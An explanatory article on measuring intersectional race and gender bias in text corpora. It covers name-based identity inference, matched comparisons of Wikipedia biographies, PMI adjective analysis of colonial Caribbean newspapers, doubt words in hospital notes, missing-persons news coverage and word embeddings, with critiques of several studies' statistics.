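Label errors can also create an interaction where none exists. Suppose the papers give non-white people 30 fewer words than white people, among both women and men, so there is no interaction. If 1% of white people of each gender are mislabeled as non-white, they make up a third of the group labeled non-white women but 46% of the group labeled non-white men, because the ratio of non-white to white people is lower among men. The measured racial gap then falls to 20 words among women and about 16 among men. An auditor would report an interaction of about 4 words that comes entirely from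 the label errors.

### Name labels for combined groups

Language models do not always infer race from names more accurately than older tools. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) gave three language models the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, labelled only half of the voters, skipping three quarters of the Black voters, and was right about 89.3% of those it labelled. An older tool reached 94.1% when the researchers kept only the half of its labels with the highest confidence.

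Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labeled were younger on average than Black voters overall. By its labels, white voters were about 10 years older than Black voters, when the true difference was 4.3 years. An audit that drops everyone with an unclear name can distort comparisons between groups in the same way.

The researchers also used the labels to estimate how much more often Black voters registered as Democrats than white voters did. Every tool's labels understated this gap, by 36% to 65%. A statistical method called BIRDiE came within 0.03 of the true gap of 0.53. It uses each voter's probability of belonging to each race instead of a fixed label, and refines those probabilities using the outcome being studied, in this case party registration.

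BIRDiE did much worse in a test that crossed race with gender. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used records of more than 38 million voters in six states that ask voters their race. A standard tool that combines first name, surname and neighbourhood correctly labelled 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. It correctly labelled 85.8% of Hispanic men and 79.0% of Hispanic women. Among Black voters, it was slightly more accurate for women.

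Much of the difference comes from marriage. The tool tends to classify an Asian woman as white if she takes a white husband's surname. North Carolina's old voter files made it possible to test this because they contain the surnames women had before changing them. Among Asian women living with a man of another race who shared their current surname, the tool correctly classified 13.5% using that surname and 40.1% using their earlier one.

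These women also differ politically from other Asian women. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. BIRDiE assumes that surname and politics are unrelated once race and place are known, but here they are related. The method estimated the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters at 9.4 percentage points, but the actual gap was 5.2.

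Text audits that sort authors by surname face the same risk, though its size will vary. Among the scholars Lockhart and colleagues surveyed, women and men were about equally likely to have their race mislabelled, but 15% of the mislabelled women had published under another surname, compared with 7% of the mislabelled men. Dasanaike recommends repeating the analysis without married surnames, or with maiden names where available, and reporting how much the result changes.

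### Objections to inferring identity

Some researchers think auditors should not use name tools at all. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that nobody can know a tool's error rate without asking the people concerned, and that a rate measured in one population is a poor guide to the rate in another. Their ethical objections are that mislabelling can hurt people, particularly transgender people, and that name tools can help a government identify a persecuted minority. One published dataset of authors' genders misgendered scientists in the researchers' own field and listed some under names they no longer used.

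The usual defence of automated inference is that there is no alternative. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, agreed that asking people is more accurate and more ethical, but considered automated methods unavoidable in large studies of historical data. In *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora* (2019), however, the same two researchers and two colleagues concluded that analyses of publications could include all genders only if nobody used names or photographs as a proxy for gender. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) defends using inference to estimate totals across whole research communities, but concedes that it cannot recover anyone's own gender identity or ethnicity.

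The objections are strongest when an auditor wants to know who wrote the texts. If the question is how others write about people, perceived identity is often the right measure, because an editor can react only to what they believe about a person. Gautam and colleagues accept studies of how people perceive names, and Lockhart and colleagues recommend inference when a study is about perception. The labels from Wikipedia's categories and the colonial newspapers fit this use fairly well.

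Refusing to label anyone also has a drawback, because an unequal corpus then goes unexamined. Auditors can avoid some of the harm of labeling by publishing only totals and by naming groups after what they measured. For example, they can report a finding about "tweets in African American English" without guessing the race of the people who wrote them.

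## Matching biographies so that like is compared with like

A plain comparison of men's and women's biographies on Wikipedia finds that words such as "season" and "League" are typical of men. More men than women play football for a living, so occupation is a confounder, and the difference does not by itself show that editors leave out what women achieved in sport. One remedy is a matched comparison, which pairs each text with another that is alike in every recorded attribute except the one under study.

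Field and colleagues built comparisons of this kind from their 444,045 biographies of living people. The work won the Wikimedia Foundation's research award in 2023, according to Allen School's *Wiki win* (2023). They collected the articles in March 2020 and excluded stubs, which are articles that editors have barely started, along with any article that had fewer than two categories or fewer than about 100 words. The results therefore cannot show whether editors leave more stubs about one group than another.

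### Finding the nearest article

The researchers matched articles by their Wikipedia categories, which are labels that editors attach, such as "People from Falmouth". They ignored categories that describe the article instead of the person, which left 209,613 categories and an average of 9.3 per article. For each article about a woman, their algorithm searched for the article about a man with the most similar categories.

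Simply counting shared categories works badly. It gives "21st-century American politicians" as much weight as "Members of the United States House of Representatives from Maine", although the second is far more informative about a person. It also favours men with many categories, because they have more chances to share one.

To give rare categories more weight, the researchers used TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from search engines. In its usual form, a category that appears in *n* of *N* articles has the weight log(*N*/*n*). With 444,045 articles, a category with 20 members gets a weight of 10.0, and one with 20,000 members gets 3.1. Each article becomes a vector, a list with one number per category, which is zero for every category the article lacks. The similarity of two articles *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

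similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Because the formula multiplies the two articles' weights, sharing the 20-member category adds about ten times as much to the numerator as sharing the 20,000-member one.

Dividing by vector length stops the algorithm from choosing men just because they have many categories, but it can favor men with too few. Suppose every category has a weight of 1 and a woman has four categories. One man has two categories, both of which she shares. Another has nine, including all four of hers. The first man scores 2/(2 × 1.41) = 0.71 and the second 4/(2 × 3) = 0.67, so the algorithm picks the man who shares half as many categories with her. Articles with few categories also tend to be short, so often choosing them would make women's articles look long by comparison.

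The researchers corrected this with pivot-slope normalisation, which Singhal and colleagues introduced in 1996. It replaces the candidate's length |*b*| with

(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × |*b*|

where the pivot *p* is a typical length and the slope *s* is a number between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 changes nothing, and a slope of 0 divides every candidate by the same number. With a pivot of 3 and a slope of 0.3, the man with two categories scores 0.40 and the man with nine still scores 0.67, so the algorithm now picks the better match.

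The highest-scoring candidate becomes the article's partner, and articles without a close enough partner drop out. Matching kept 64,828 of the 108,915 articles about cisgender women and 134 of the 261 about transgender women. The results therefore describe women who have a male counterpart on Wikipedia. Articles about women in occupations with hardly any men were probably more likely to drop out, and editors may treat these women differently.

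### Checking the balance

An auditor can test whether matching worked by comparing how common each category is in the two sets of articles. The standardised mean difference does this:

(mean of target − mean of partners) / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2)

The mean is the share of articles in the category, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations in the two sets. If 8% of the women and 5% of their partners are in "American lawyers", the standardized difference is 0.12. Statisticians often accept values below 0.1, so this category would need attention.

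The researchers also ran the algorithm on random sets of articles. Since a random set has no distinguishing trait, the articles matched to it should have about as many categories and use similar words. An algorithm that produces a gap here would also produce one in a real audit.

### What matching changes

After matching, "season" and "League" disappeared from the list of words most typical of men, and "actress" disappeared from the women's list. "Husband" stayed on the women's list, and "wife" appeared on the men's.

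Matching also reversed the racial gaps in article length. The reference group is unmarked Americans, who are mostly white and whose articles averaged 711.4 words before matching.

| Group | Average words, unmatched | Average words, matched | Average words, unmarked partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 902.0 | 942.8 | 955.5 |
| Asian American | 741.3 | 795.6 | 854.6 |
| Hispanic/Latinx American | 972.5 | 1,017.4 | 1,028.1 |

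Without matching, articles about African Americans look 191 words longer on average than those about unmarked Americans, but with matching they are 13 words shorter. Nearly all of the change comes from the choice of matched articles, which average 244 words longer than articles about unmarked Americans as a whole. Part of the original gap probably came from using categories to assign race, which favours longer articles.

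A gap of 13 words is tiny in articles of more than 900 words. The Asian American gap of 59 words is more substantial, and so is the gap in the number of languages. Articles about Asian Americans were available in an average of 6.0 languages, and the articles matched with them in 7.1. For African Americans, the averages were 6.2 and 6.8.

Some of this may be due to the age of the articles. Those about African and Asian Americans were on average 7 to 8 months newer than the articles they were matched with, so translators had less time to get to them. But that difference is only about 5 or 6% of the matched articles' age, and the articles were available in 9% fewer languages for African Americans and 15% fewer for Asian Americans. If translations accumulate steadily, age explains only part of the gap.

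### When matching removes too much

Matching on occupation can also remove part of the inequality an auditor is looking for. Suppose that articles about politicians average 1,000 words and articles about teachers 400, regardless of race. If 40% of the white people with articles are politicians and the rest are teachers, their articles average 640 words. If only 20% of the Black people with articles are politicians and the rest are teachers, theirs average 520. Matching on occupation removes this 120-word gap. But if parties and voters kept Black candidates out of office, the gap resulted from discrimination, and the matched comparison hides that discrimination.

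An auditor should match biographies on occupation to find out whether editors treat similar people alike, but the unmatched figures are better for finding out what readers encounter. Auditors who publish only the matched gap answer a narrower question than most readers will assume.

Field and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that it may be impossible to separate race from other variables because it is so bound up with American society. They also list three possible reasons why an article about a woman is short: editors may have written it carelessly, little may have been published about her, or society may have made it harder for her to achieve as much as a man. Matching reduces the influence of the last reason but cannot distinguish between the other two.

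Another weakness of matching on categories is that editors assign the categories as well as write the text. If they neglect an article about a woman, it may have too few categories as well as too little text. The algorithm could then pair her with a man whose article is equally neglected, and the comparison would not show the neglect.

### African American women and three sets of partners

The researchers also compared articles about African American women with those about three other groups, matching them afresh each time.

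| Partners | Languages, African American women | Languages, partners | Words, African American women | Words, partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked American women | 5.93 | 7.19 | 906.8 | 864.8 |
| African American men | 6.42 | 6.60 | 1,036.8 | 1,005.4 |
| Unmarked American men | 6.10 | 5.62 | 1,012.5 | 958.5 |

Articles about African American women were available in 1.26 fewer languages than those about similar unmarked women and 0.18 fewer than those about similar African American men, but in 0.48 more than those about similar unmarked men. The last result is surprising because, in the single-axis comparisons, articles about women and articles about African Americans were both available in fewer languages than the articles they were matched with. One would expect a group with both disadvantages to be furthest behind unmarked men.

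The researchers include the gaps with unmarked women and unmarked men among their main findings, but not the gap with African American men. A rough calculation suggests why. If there were 2,000 pairs, and the number of languages typically varied by about 8 between articles, chance alone would move a gap by about 0.25. Chance could then easily produce a gap of 0.18, while a gap of 0.48 would be borderline and one of 1.26 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

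The articles about African American women were also longer in all three comparisons, by 31 to 54 words. An auditor who measured only length would conclude that Wikipedia covers these women slightly better than everyone else.

These gaps cannot be treated as steps between the four cells of a two-by-two table and used to calculate an interaction, because the word counts are inconsistent. Articles on African American women are 54 words longer than those on unmarked men and 31 words longer than those on African American men, which would make articles on African American men 23 words longer than those on unmarked men. Articles on African American women are also 42 words longer than those on unmarked women. If African Americans of both genders have longer articles than their unmarked counterparts, African Americans as a whole should too, but in the direct comparison their articles are 13 words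 shorter.

Chance may account for some of the contradiction, but the comparisons also involve different people. African American women average 5.93, 6.42 or 6.10 languages depending on the comparison group, because different women lack a close match each time. The unmarked men in the table are those who most resemble African American women, and men who resemble African American men could have quite different articles.

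The single-axis results do not fit into the chain either, because the comparison of women with men covers people of every nationality, while the comparisons by race cover only Americans. Women's biographies could be available in fewer languages than men's overall, even if American women's were available in more than American men's.

To calculate an interaction, an auditor could match each African American woman with one person from each of the other three groups and keep only the women who have a close match in all three. All four averages would then describe similar people, but the sample would be smaller.

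### The glass ceiling

If African American women have to be more famous than unmarked men to get an article, that could also explain their lead, since more famous people have articles in more languages.

In *Women through the glass ceiling*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016) tested this idea for women as a whole, using 893,380 biographies on English Wikipedia, of which 15.5% were about women. They reasoned that if Wikipedia has a glass ceiling, it should contain fewer women than men, but the women should be more notable on average. They also expected the shortage of women to be worst among "local heroes", people with articles in only a few languages, because editors have the most discretion over borderline cases.

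The researchers measured notability by the number of language editions with an article about the person, and used a regression to control for profession and decade of birth. As a check from outside Wikipedia, they counted the countries and months in which a person's name drew enough Google searches to register. Women were slightly more notable than men, and the shortage of women was indeed greater among local heroes than among "superstars" with articles in almost every edition. The researchers caution that they cannot tell whether Wikipedia's editors hold women to a higher standard or copy newspapers and books that do.

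The number of languages alone cannot establish bias, because both a high and a low number can be read as evidence of it. Wagner and colleagues read a high number as a sign that women had to meet a higher standard, whereas in a comparison of coverage, a low number suggests that editors neglect the group.

The two studies also found opposite results, since the women's biographies matched in 2020 were available in fewer languages than the biographies they were paired with. The later study matched people much more closely, but Wikipedia had also changed. Volunteers had spent several years adding articles about women, and recent articles have fewer translations. A lower standard for including women would have a similar effect if it admitted women who were less well known. To separate these explanations, researchers need a list of people who could have had an article, including those who have none.

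### Sociologists with and without an article

Adams et al. (2019) made such a list for American sociology. They recorded 2,978 faculty members in 96 departments at research universities in autumn 2014 and checked who had a Wikipedia biography. They coded race and gender by hand from photographs, names, CVs and web pages. About 16% of the men and 7% of the women had a biography. By race, the figures were about 14% for white sociologists and 7% for the others.

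Part of the gap reflects seniority. The women and minority sociologists were more often early in their careers, and their median H-index was lower. A scholar with an H-index of 10 has ten publications cited at least ten times each. Adams et al. therefore used logistic regression to compare people with the same H-index, rank, decade of PhD and type of department. Women's odds of having an article were still 0.75 times men's, and non-white sociologists' odds were 0.72 times those of white sociologists. If a man has a 16% chance of having an article, a comparable woman has a chance of about 12.5%. Both estimates are only just statistically significant, because their 95% confidence intervals extend to 0.99.

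The controls probably remove some of the bias they should leave in, as matching on occupation can. Women and scholars of colour receive fewer citations partly because of their gender or race, so an auditor who holds citations constant treats some of the discrimination as a difference in merit. The researchers call their measure conservative for this reason.

Among sociologists who had an article, men had a higher median H-index than women, 27 against 22. This doesn't rule out a glass ceiling, because men in the departments had higher scores to begin with, and that difference carries over to those with an article even if women face a higher bar. Comparing the chances of having an article for men and women with the same record is a better test than comparing the average scores of those who have one. Women with the same record as men were less likely to have an article.

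The regression has no term for the combination of race and gender, so it multiplies the two odds ratios, which would put a non-white woman's odds at 0.54 times those of a comparable white man. Adams et al. also report a rate for each of the four groups, without controls: 24% of white men, 11% of white women, 13% of minority men and 10% of minority women. Taken at face value, these rates are similar for every group except white men, whose rate is much higher. The gender gap would be 13 percentage points among white sociologists and only 3 among minority sociologists.

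These four rates cannot describe the same people as the earlier percentages. If 11% of white women and 10% of minority women had a biography, the figure for all women could not be 7%. The paper's breakdown by H-index adds up to about 540 people with a biography, but only 362 sociologists in the departments had one in 2016. Wikipedia had biographies of 553 living American sociologists in total. The four rates may therefore include people from outside the departments who entered the data only because they had a biography. Since most sociologists on Wikipedia are white men, this would inflate the rate for white men most.

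The changes over time show more about how race and gender combine. White women's share of the sociologists on Wikipedia rose from 17% in 2005 to 22% in 2016, while the shares of non-white women and men hardly changed. A count by gender alone would have shown progress for women without showing that the gain was among white women.

Women are now more likely than men to have a Wikipedia article in some fields, including biology at American research universities. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the male biologists with articles had more publications and citations than the women with articles, and that the researchers concluded that men now have to meet a higher standard. The averages alone would not support that conclusion, for the same reason as in sociology. But the researchers also sorted the professors into 13 groups by H-index,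 and in the nine groups with the most research output, women were significantly more likely than men to have an article.

Bayer and Czarking0 describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, in which women's odds of having an article on German Wikipedia were about 1.4 times those of comparable men. Women had this advantage only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Neither study gives results by race, so the women with an advantage may be mostly white, as they were in sociology.

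### Deletion debates

Any editor can also nominate an existing article for deletion, and others then debate whether the subject is notable enough. In *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*, Hickey reports that women had between 17 and 18% of biographies from 2017 to 2020 but consistently more than 25% of those nominated in a given month. Gender may matter less once the debate starts. In 6,323 debates about academics, Adams et al. found that outcomes for women and men differed by only one percentage point. Articles about women are newer on average, and newer articles may attract more nominations, so editors' views of women may not fully explain the excess of nominations.

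Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi examined gender and race together in a 2023 study of 843 academics whose biographies editors had nominated for deletion. They scored each person's presence in the news. White men whose biographies were kept had significantly higher scores than white men whose biographies were not. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind within the groups of white women, minority men or minority women, and concluded that news coverage protects only white men's biographies from deletion.

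XOR'easter and Bayer (2023), in *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*, object that the study had 419 white men but only 69 minority women. If scores vary equally in both groups, the difference between kept and deleted articles has to be about two and a half times as large among minority women to reach significance. The gap in median scores was larger for minority women than for white men, so the data do not show that news coverage matters less for them. The critics add that the study validated its score with counts of search results, which Wikipedia's guidelines tell editors not to use to judge notability.

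The study also looked at debates in which editors said it was "too soon" for an article. CITAP's *“Too Soon” to Count?*, a summary from the research centre where Tripodi works, reports that women of all races were more likely than men to get this label, even though the women were on average further along in their careers. That average is shaky, because the researchers gave a career score of zero to anyone they did not count as an academic. As XOR'easter and Bayer point out, a graduate student and a senior scientist at a large company would both get a zero.

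## Counting the words used for each group

Biographies of equal length can still describe their subjects very differently. The simplest way to look for such differences in a corpus is to collect the adjectives writers use for each person, then find which ones they use for a group more often than chance would predict.

### Pointwise mutual information

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 adjectives about people, 2,000 of them about women and 8,000 about men. "Beautiful" occurs 50 times, 40 of them about women. Women receive 20% of all the adjectives, so by chance they would get about 10 of the 50, a quarter of the actual count.

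Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio. For a group *a* and a word *w*,

PMI(*a*, *w*) = log₂ [ p(*a*, *w*) / (p(*a*) × p(*w*)) ]

Here p(*a*, *w*) is the share of all adjectives that are the word *w* used about group *a*, p(*a*) is the share that are about the group, and p(*w*) is the share that are the word *w*. For women and "beautiful", the PMI is log₂[0.004 / (0.2 × 0.005)] = log₂ 4 = 2. Writers use the word for men 10 times instead of the expected 40, so the PMI is −2. A PMI of zero means that writers use the word for the group exactly as often as expected by chance.

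To get a single figure for gender, an auditor can subtract the men's PMI from the women's. The overall frequency of the word cancels out, which leaves the logarithm of the ratio between two rates:

log₂ [ p(*w* | women) / p(*w* | men) ]

In the example, the difference is 4, so "beautiful" makes up 2⁴ = 16 times as large a share of the adjectives used for women as of those used for men.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) applied a more elaborate version of this method to English books published between 1520 and 2008. It found that, among the 200 positive, negative and neutral adjectives most strongly associated with each gender, those for women were more often about bodies and emotions. Because the study compared only women with men, it cannot show whether authors wrote this way about all women or mainly about white women.

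### Adjectives in Caribbean newspapers

Borenstein and colleagues used PMI to compare descriptions by gender and race in their corpus of colonial newspapers, which has 13,148 files and 5.9 million sentences. Most of the text comes from a database of Caribbean papers printed between 1718 and 1876, and the rest comes from papers published in the Danish colony of Saint Croix.

The researchers had only scans of the pages, so they used software to convert them to text. The software often misread the old long *s* as an *f*, turning "house" into "houfe" and "sold" into "fold". They corrected simple errors automatically, but many remained. Their list of common misspellings includes "levely" for "lovely" and "ayreeable" for "agreeable". A program that counts words treats each misspelling as a separate adjective.

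They then used a language tool to collect the adjectives directly attached to each mention of a person. This picks up "beautiful" in "his beautiful bride" but not in "the bride was beautiful". The method misses some descriptions, but it also excludes words that merely occur near a person, which would influence a word embedding.

Each adjective received two coordinates. One is its PMI with women minus its PMI with men, and the other is its PMI with non-white people minus its PMI with white people. Plotted on a plane, the adjectives fall into four corners, for which the researchers give these examples:

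| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | brave, ingenious | pretty, beautiful, murdered |
| **Non-white** | active, tall | elderly |

"Sick" and "blind" each leaned towards a different race, but neither leaned towards a gender. The researchers concluded that conventional gender bias, in which writers praise women for their looks and men for courage or skill, appeared only for white people.

### What a word's position can show

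That conclusion is about an interaction, namely that the gender gap differs by race. But each coordinate compares groups along only one axis. The first pools white and non-white people, and the second pools women and men. The table below shows how many of each of the four groups' 1,000 adjectives are "pretty" in three invented corpora.

| Corpus | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
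|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In all three corpora, "pretty" is used 60 times for women and 30 for men, and 60 times for white people and 30 for non-white people. Its coordinates are therefore always the same, +1 towards women and +1 towards white people, which puts it in the white women's corner. In corpus 1, women of both races get the word twice as often as men, so the ratios show no interaction. In corpus 2, women get it more often than men among white people, but less often among non-white people. In corpus 3, writers call white women pretty no more often than white men or non-white women.

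In the real corpus, the gender coordinate carries almost no information about non-white people, who make up only 2% of the women and 1% of the men. A word could have the opposite gender slant for them with little change in its coordinate. The word "active" falls in the non-white men's corner, but the advertisement that the researchers print as an example of its use offers a "STRONG active NEGRO GIRL, about 24 Years of Age".

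The plane is more informative about words that writers use almost exclusively for women, such as "pretty". Women are 18% of the people labelled non-white and 13% of those labelled white, so "pretty" would have leaned towards the non-white side if the papers had used it equally often for women of both races and never for men. It leaned towards the white side, so the papers probably used it more often for white women. "Brave" and "ingenious" are harder to interpret because most people in both racial groups are men and the plane cannot show how the papers used these words for non-white women.

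Direct counts for the four groups would show whether race and gender interact. An auditor could calculate the ratio of how often a word describes women to how often it describes men, first among non-white people and then among white people, and divide the first ratio by the second. A result of 1 would mean there is no interaction on the ratio scale. Borenstein and colleagues had already sorted people into the combined groups, so they would have needed no new labels.

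### Rare words and small groups

When words are counted directly, PMI exaggerates associations that rest on rare events. Suppose a corpus has 200,000 adjectives, of which 500 describe non-white women. A word that occurs 100 times would be expected to describe them 0.25 times by chance. If it does so 20 times, that is strong evidence of an association, and its PMI is log₂ 80, or 6.3. But a word that occurs only once, and happens to describe a non-white woman, has a PMI of log₂ 400, or 8.6. Ranking by PMI would put the second word above the first, even though its single use might be a scanning error.

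Absent words are just as misleading. If an adjective makes up one in every 1,000 used for each group, there is about a 60% chance that it will not appear among the 500 used for non-white women. Its PMI for non-white women would then be minus infinity. A single use would raise the PMI to 1, and the auditor would report that writers use the word for non-white women twice as often as expected.

Auditors usually ignore words below some minimum count, or add a small constant to every count to prevent extreme ratios. Neither method makes up for missing evidence in the corpus. Repeated advertisements can also inflate counts, since 20 uses of a word may all come from one notice that ran for weeks. It is safer to count how many different people a word describes.

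Borenstein and colleagues also traced words over three periods, and dividing the data this way makes the groups even smaller. Over time, "free" became more closely associated with men, and "poor" with women and non-white people. The earliest period, 1751 to 1790, has about 14% of the newspaper issues. If the 1,548 non-white women are spread evenly across issues, only about 220 of them appear in that period, so an apparent trend could easily be based on a few notices. Some of those 220 may also be white women or ships that the software mislabelled.

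### Positive words in advertisements for enslaved women

One way around rare words is to score all of a group's adjectives together. Borenstein and colleagues used the NRC-VAD lexicon, in which people rated about 20,000 English words for valence (how good or bad the word is), dominance (how strong or weak) and arousal (how active or passive). A group's score is the average rating of its adjectives, weighted by how often each occurs:

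score = Σ (rating × count) / Σ count

If a corpus describes a group as "healthy" six times and "lame" four times, and these words have made-up valence ratings of 0.9 and 0.2, the group's score is the average, (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2)/10 = 0.62. The score excludes words missing from the lexicon, including most misspellings.

Dominance was lower for women than for men and lower for non-white people than for white people. It rose over time for the disadvantaged groups but remained lower than for white men. Valence was highest for non-white women and lowest for non-white men.

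This is better evidence of an interaction than the plane, because the researchers scored the combined groups directly. The non-white group had the higher valence among women but the lower valence among men. When a gap changes direction like this, there is an interaction whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The researchers suggest that the high valence for non-white women comes from advertisements selling enslaved women or hiring them out, in which an agreeable character raised the price. The notice about the 24-year-old goes on to call her "a good Cook". Such words show what the seller wanted readers to believe, so the high valence does not mean that the papers' writers respected non-white women.

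This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since sellers had the same reason to praise men. Perhaps men appeared more often in runaway notices or reports of uprisings, where the writers had no reason to flatter them. An auditor could test this by scoring advertisements for sale, runaway notices and news reports separately. Separate scores would also help with comparisons by race, because the type of text is a confounder. The papers had to describe an enslaved person's appearance in a sale or runaway notice, and non-white people probably appeared in the corpus through such notices far more often than white people did.

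A word's meaning also depends on period and context. The lexicon records how people rated words in the 2010s, but Borenstein and colleagues suspect that the meaning of "poor" shifted from poverty towards pity during the years they studied. They also cite a notice about a man named Dick with a "blind mark", which probably refers to an illegible brand on his skin, not his eyesight.

### Doubt in hospital notes

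Some auditors choose the words in advance instead of searching for words that separate the groups. Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023), in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, looked for language suggesting that doctors did not believe their patients. They compared notes written at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 about women and men in four racial groups: white, Black, Asian and Latino.

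Their lists cover words that report a statement without endorsing it ("complains", "says"), cast doubt on it ("claims", "insists"), describe the patient negatively ("combative", "exaggerate") or carry a stigma ("user", "faking"). They counted exact matches and divided by the patient's number of records, so that a long stay would not by itself raise the count. They concluded that analyzing race and gender together revealed differences in treatment that did not appear when analyzing either alone.

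The counts are hard to interpret because "complains of chest pain" is ordinary medical language and does not necessarily express doubt. Andrews and colleagues accepted that their words do not always express disbelief, so they counted a patient as unfairly treated only if the rate of these words in the patient's records exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at 10% of the highest rate found for any patient, a figure they call arbitrary. Every result therefore depends on one extreme case. If the highest rate is 20 words per record, the threshold is 2. If a patient with a rate of 40 joins the data, the threshold rises to 4, and patients with rates between 2 and 4 no longer count as unfairly treated, although their records have not changed.

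One of their fairness tests is also too strict for small groups. It requires the rates for any two groups to be within about 1% of each other. The smallest group, Asian women, has 512 patients. If doctors treated everyone alike and 20% of patients crossed the threshold, chance would typically move the Asian women's rate by 1.8 percentage points, or 9% of its value, so equal treatment would usually fail the test.

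The group sizes add up to 43,184, but the researchers say that 32,864 patients remained after cleaning. They combined notes by patient and diagnosis, so the larger total may count some people more than once.

### Professors and actors

Word lists also miss descriptions that use none of the listed words. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) tested how well lists identify agentic sentences, which show someone leading or taking initiative, and communal ones, which show someone helping or caring. Word lists classified only 46.65% of the sentences correctly, compared with 91.69% for a language model trained for the task. ChatGPT wrote the test sentences as paraphrases meant to sound agentic or communal, so the trained model may do less well on ordinary prose.

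To measure bias in text written by language models, the researchers had three models from 2023 and 2024 write biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors. The reviews by ChatGPT and Llama 3 portrayed Black women as the least agentic of all the professors. The researchers also compared the models with human writers, but only by gender, because they found no public dataset that recorded race. The finding about Black women therefore shows a bias in the models' writing, and only suggests that student reviews might contain a similar one.

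Wan and Chang measure bias as the variance of the groups' agency scores. For Llama 3's reviews, the variance was 68 across genders, 86 across races and 125 across the combined groups. They describe the intersectional bias as remarkably higher than the bias by gender or race alone, but if gender and race both affect the scores, the combined variance has to be high even if their effects simply add up. Assuming four races, equal numbers of reviews and the standard formula for a sample variance, the two separate effects would produce a variance of about 112, leaving only about 13 for the interaction.

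Other studies look at the kind of language used instead of how favourable it is. *Linguistic Bias in Collaboratively Produced Biographies* compared biographies of Black and white actors on the film website IMDb. It found that both race and gender were correlated with the use of abstract and subjective words, which were more common in white actors' biographies. "Talented", for example, is more abstract than "won two awards" and implies a lasting quality. According to earlier psychological research cited in the study, readers form better impressions of people described abstractly. If so, a vague compliment can flatter someone more than a list of achievements, and an auditor who counted only positive facts would miss this effect.

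### Missing persons in the news

News coverage of missing persons is a well-known case in which race and gender seem to combine. The journalist Gwen Ifill called it "missing white woman syndrome" in 2004. For *Missing White Woman Syndrome*, Sommers (2016) collected every article about a missing person published online in 2013 by CNN's website and three newspapers, in Chicago, Minneapolis and Atlanta. He counted articles instead of adjectives, but his counts needed a suitable baseline, as PMI does.

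Sommers begins with two teenagers who disappeared that year. Aaron Hubbard, a Black 17-year-old from Chicago, got a handful of short local stories. Hannah Anderson, a white 16-year-old from California, got more than 20 written stories and 30 videos from CNN alone. The two cases differ in race, gender and how quickly the police identified a suspect, so we cannot tell from them which difference affected the coverage.

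For the whole set of articles, Sommers looked separately at who got any coverage and how much they got. Black people and men who went missing were less likely to be covered at all, and those who were covered had fewer articles each. KPBS's *What We Know (And Don't Know) About 'Missing White Women Syndrome'* (2017) reports that half of all the articles were about white women and girls, who are about a third of the American population.

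Each group's share of the articles should be compared with its share of missing people, not its share of the population, because some groups go missing more often than others. The FBI publishes totals for missing persons by race and by gender, but not for the two combined. About 60% of missing persons are white, a category that also includes many Latinos. If half of all missing persons are female, white women could be anywhere from 10% to 50% of the total. At 50%, their half of the articles would match their share of missing persons. If race and gender are unrelated among missing persons, white women are 30% of the total and receive about 1.7 times their share of the articles. Sommers asked the FBI to publish the combined figures because of this uncertainty.

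Sommers used a regression to control for the median income of the area where each person lived, but not for physical attractiveness or the circumstances of the disappearance. A few cases can also dominate the results for a small group. About a quarter of the articles on missing Latinas concerned one case in Cleveland, in which a man had held three women captive for ten years. Two of the three were white, and Sommers wondered whether the case would have received as much attention if they had not been.

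Columbia Journalism Review's *How much coverage are you worth?* (2022) used a federal database of missing persons and 3,600 articles from 2021 to estimate how many stories a missing person would get. A young white woman in New York could expect 67 stories, and a Latino man of the same age 17. The magazine gives no figure for a young Latina or a young white man, so the gap of 50 stories can't be separated into the effects of race and gender. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. A Black man in St. Louis could expect 12 stories and a young white woman there ten times as many, almost twice the New York figure, although the magazine says that living in a big city increases coverage.

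## Measuring associations with word embeddings

Counting the adjectives next to a group's name works badly for small groups, because most adjectives never occur there. A word embedding extracts more information from the same text by giving each word a vector, a list of numbers that software learns from the words that occur near it throughout the corpus. "Nurse" and "surgeon" both tend to occur near "patient" and "ward", so their vectors are similar even if no sentence contains both words.

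Word2Vec, a widely used program, starts with random vectors and goes through the corpus, adjusting them until each word's vector predicts the neighbouring words as well as possible. GloVe, a method from 2014, fits the vectors to a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together. A vector usually has a few hundred numbers, which mean little individually. Researchers compare the directions of two vectors by cosine similarity, the measure Field and colleagues used to match biographies. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

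An auditor can train an embedding on a corpus and then check which words lie close to the words for a group. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to track stereotypes through a century of text. But "rich" and "poor" have similar vectors, because writers use them in similar sentences. A group word that lies close to "poor" may lie just as close to "rich", so the usual tests compare similarities instead of interpreting each one alone.

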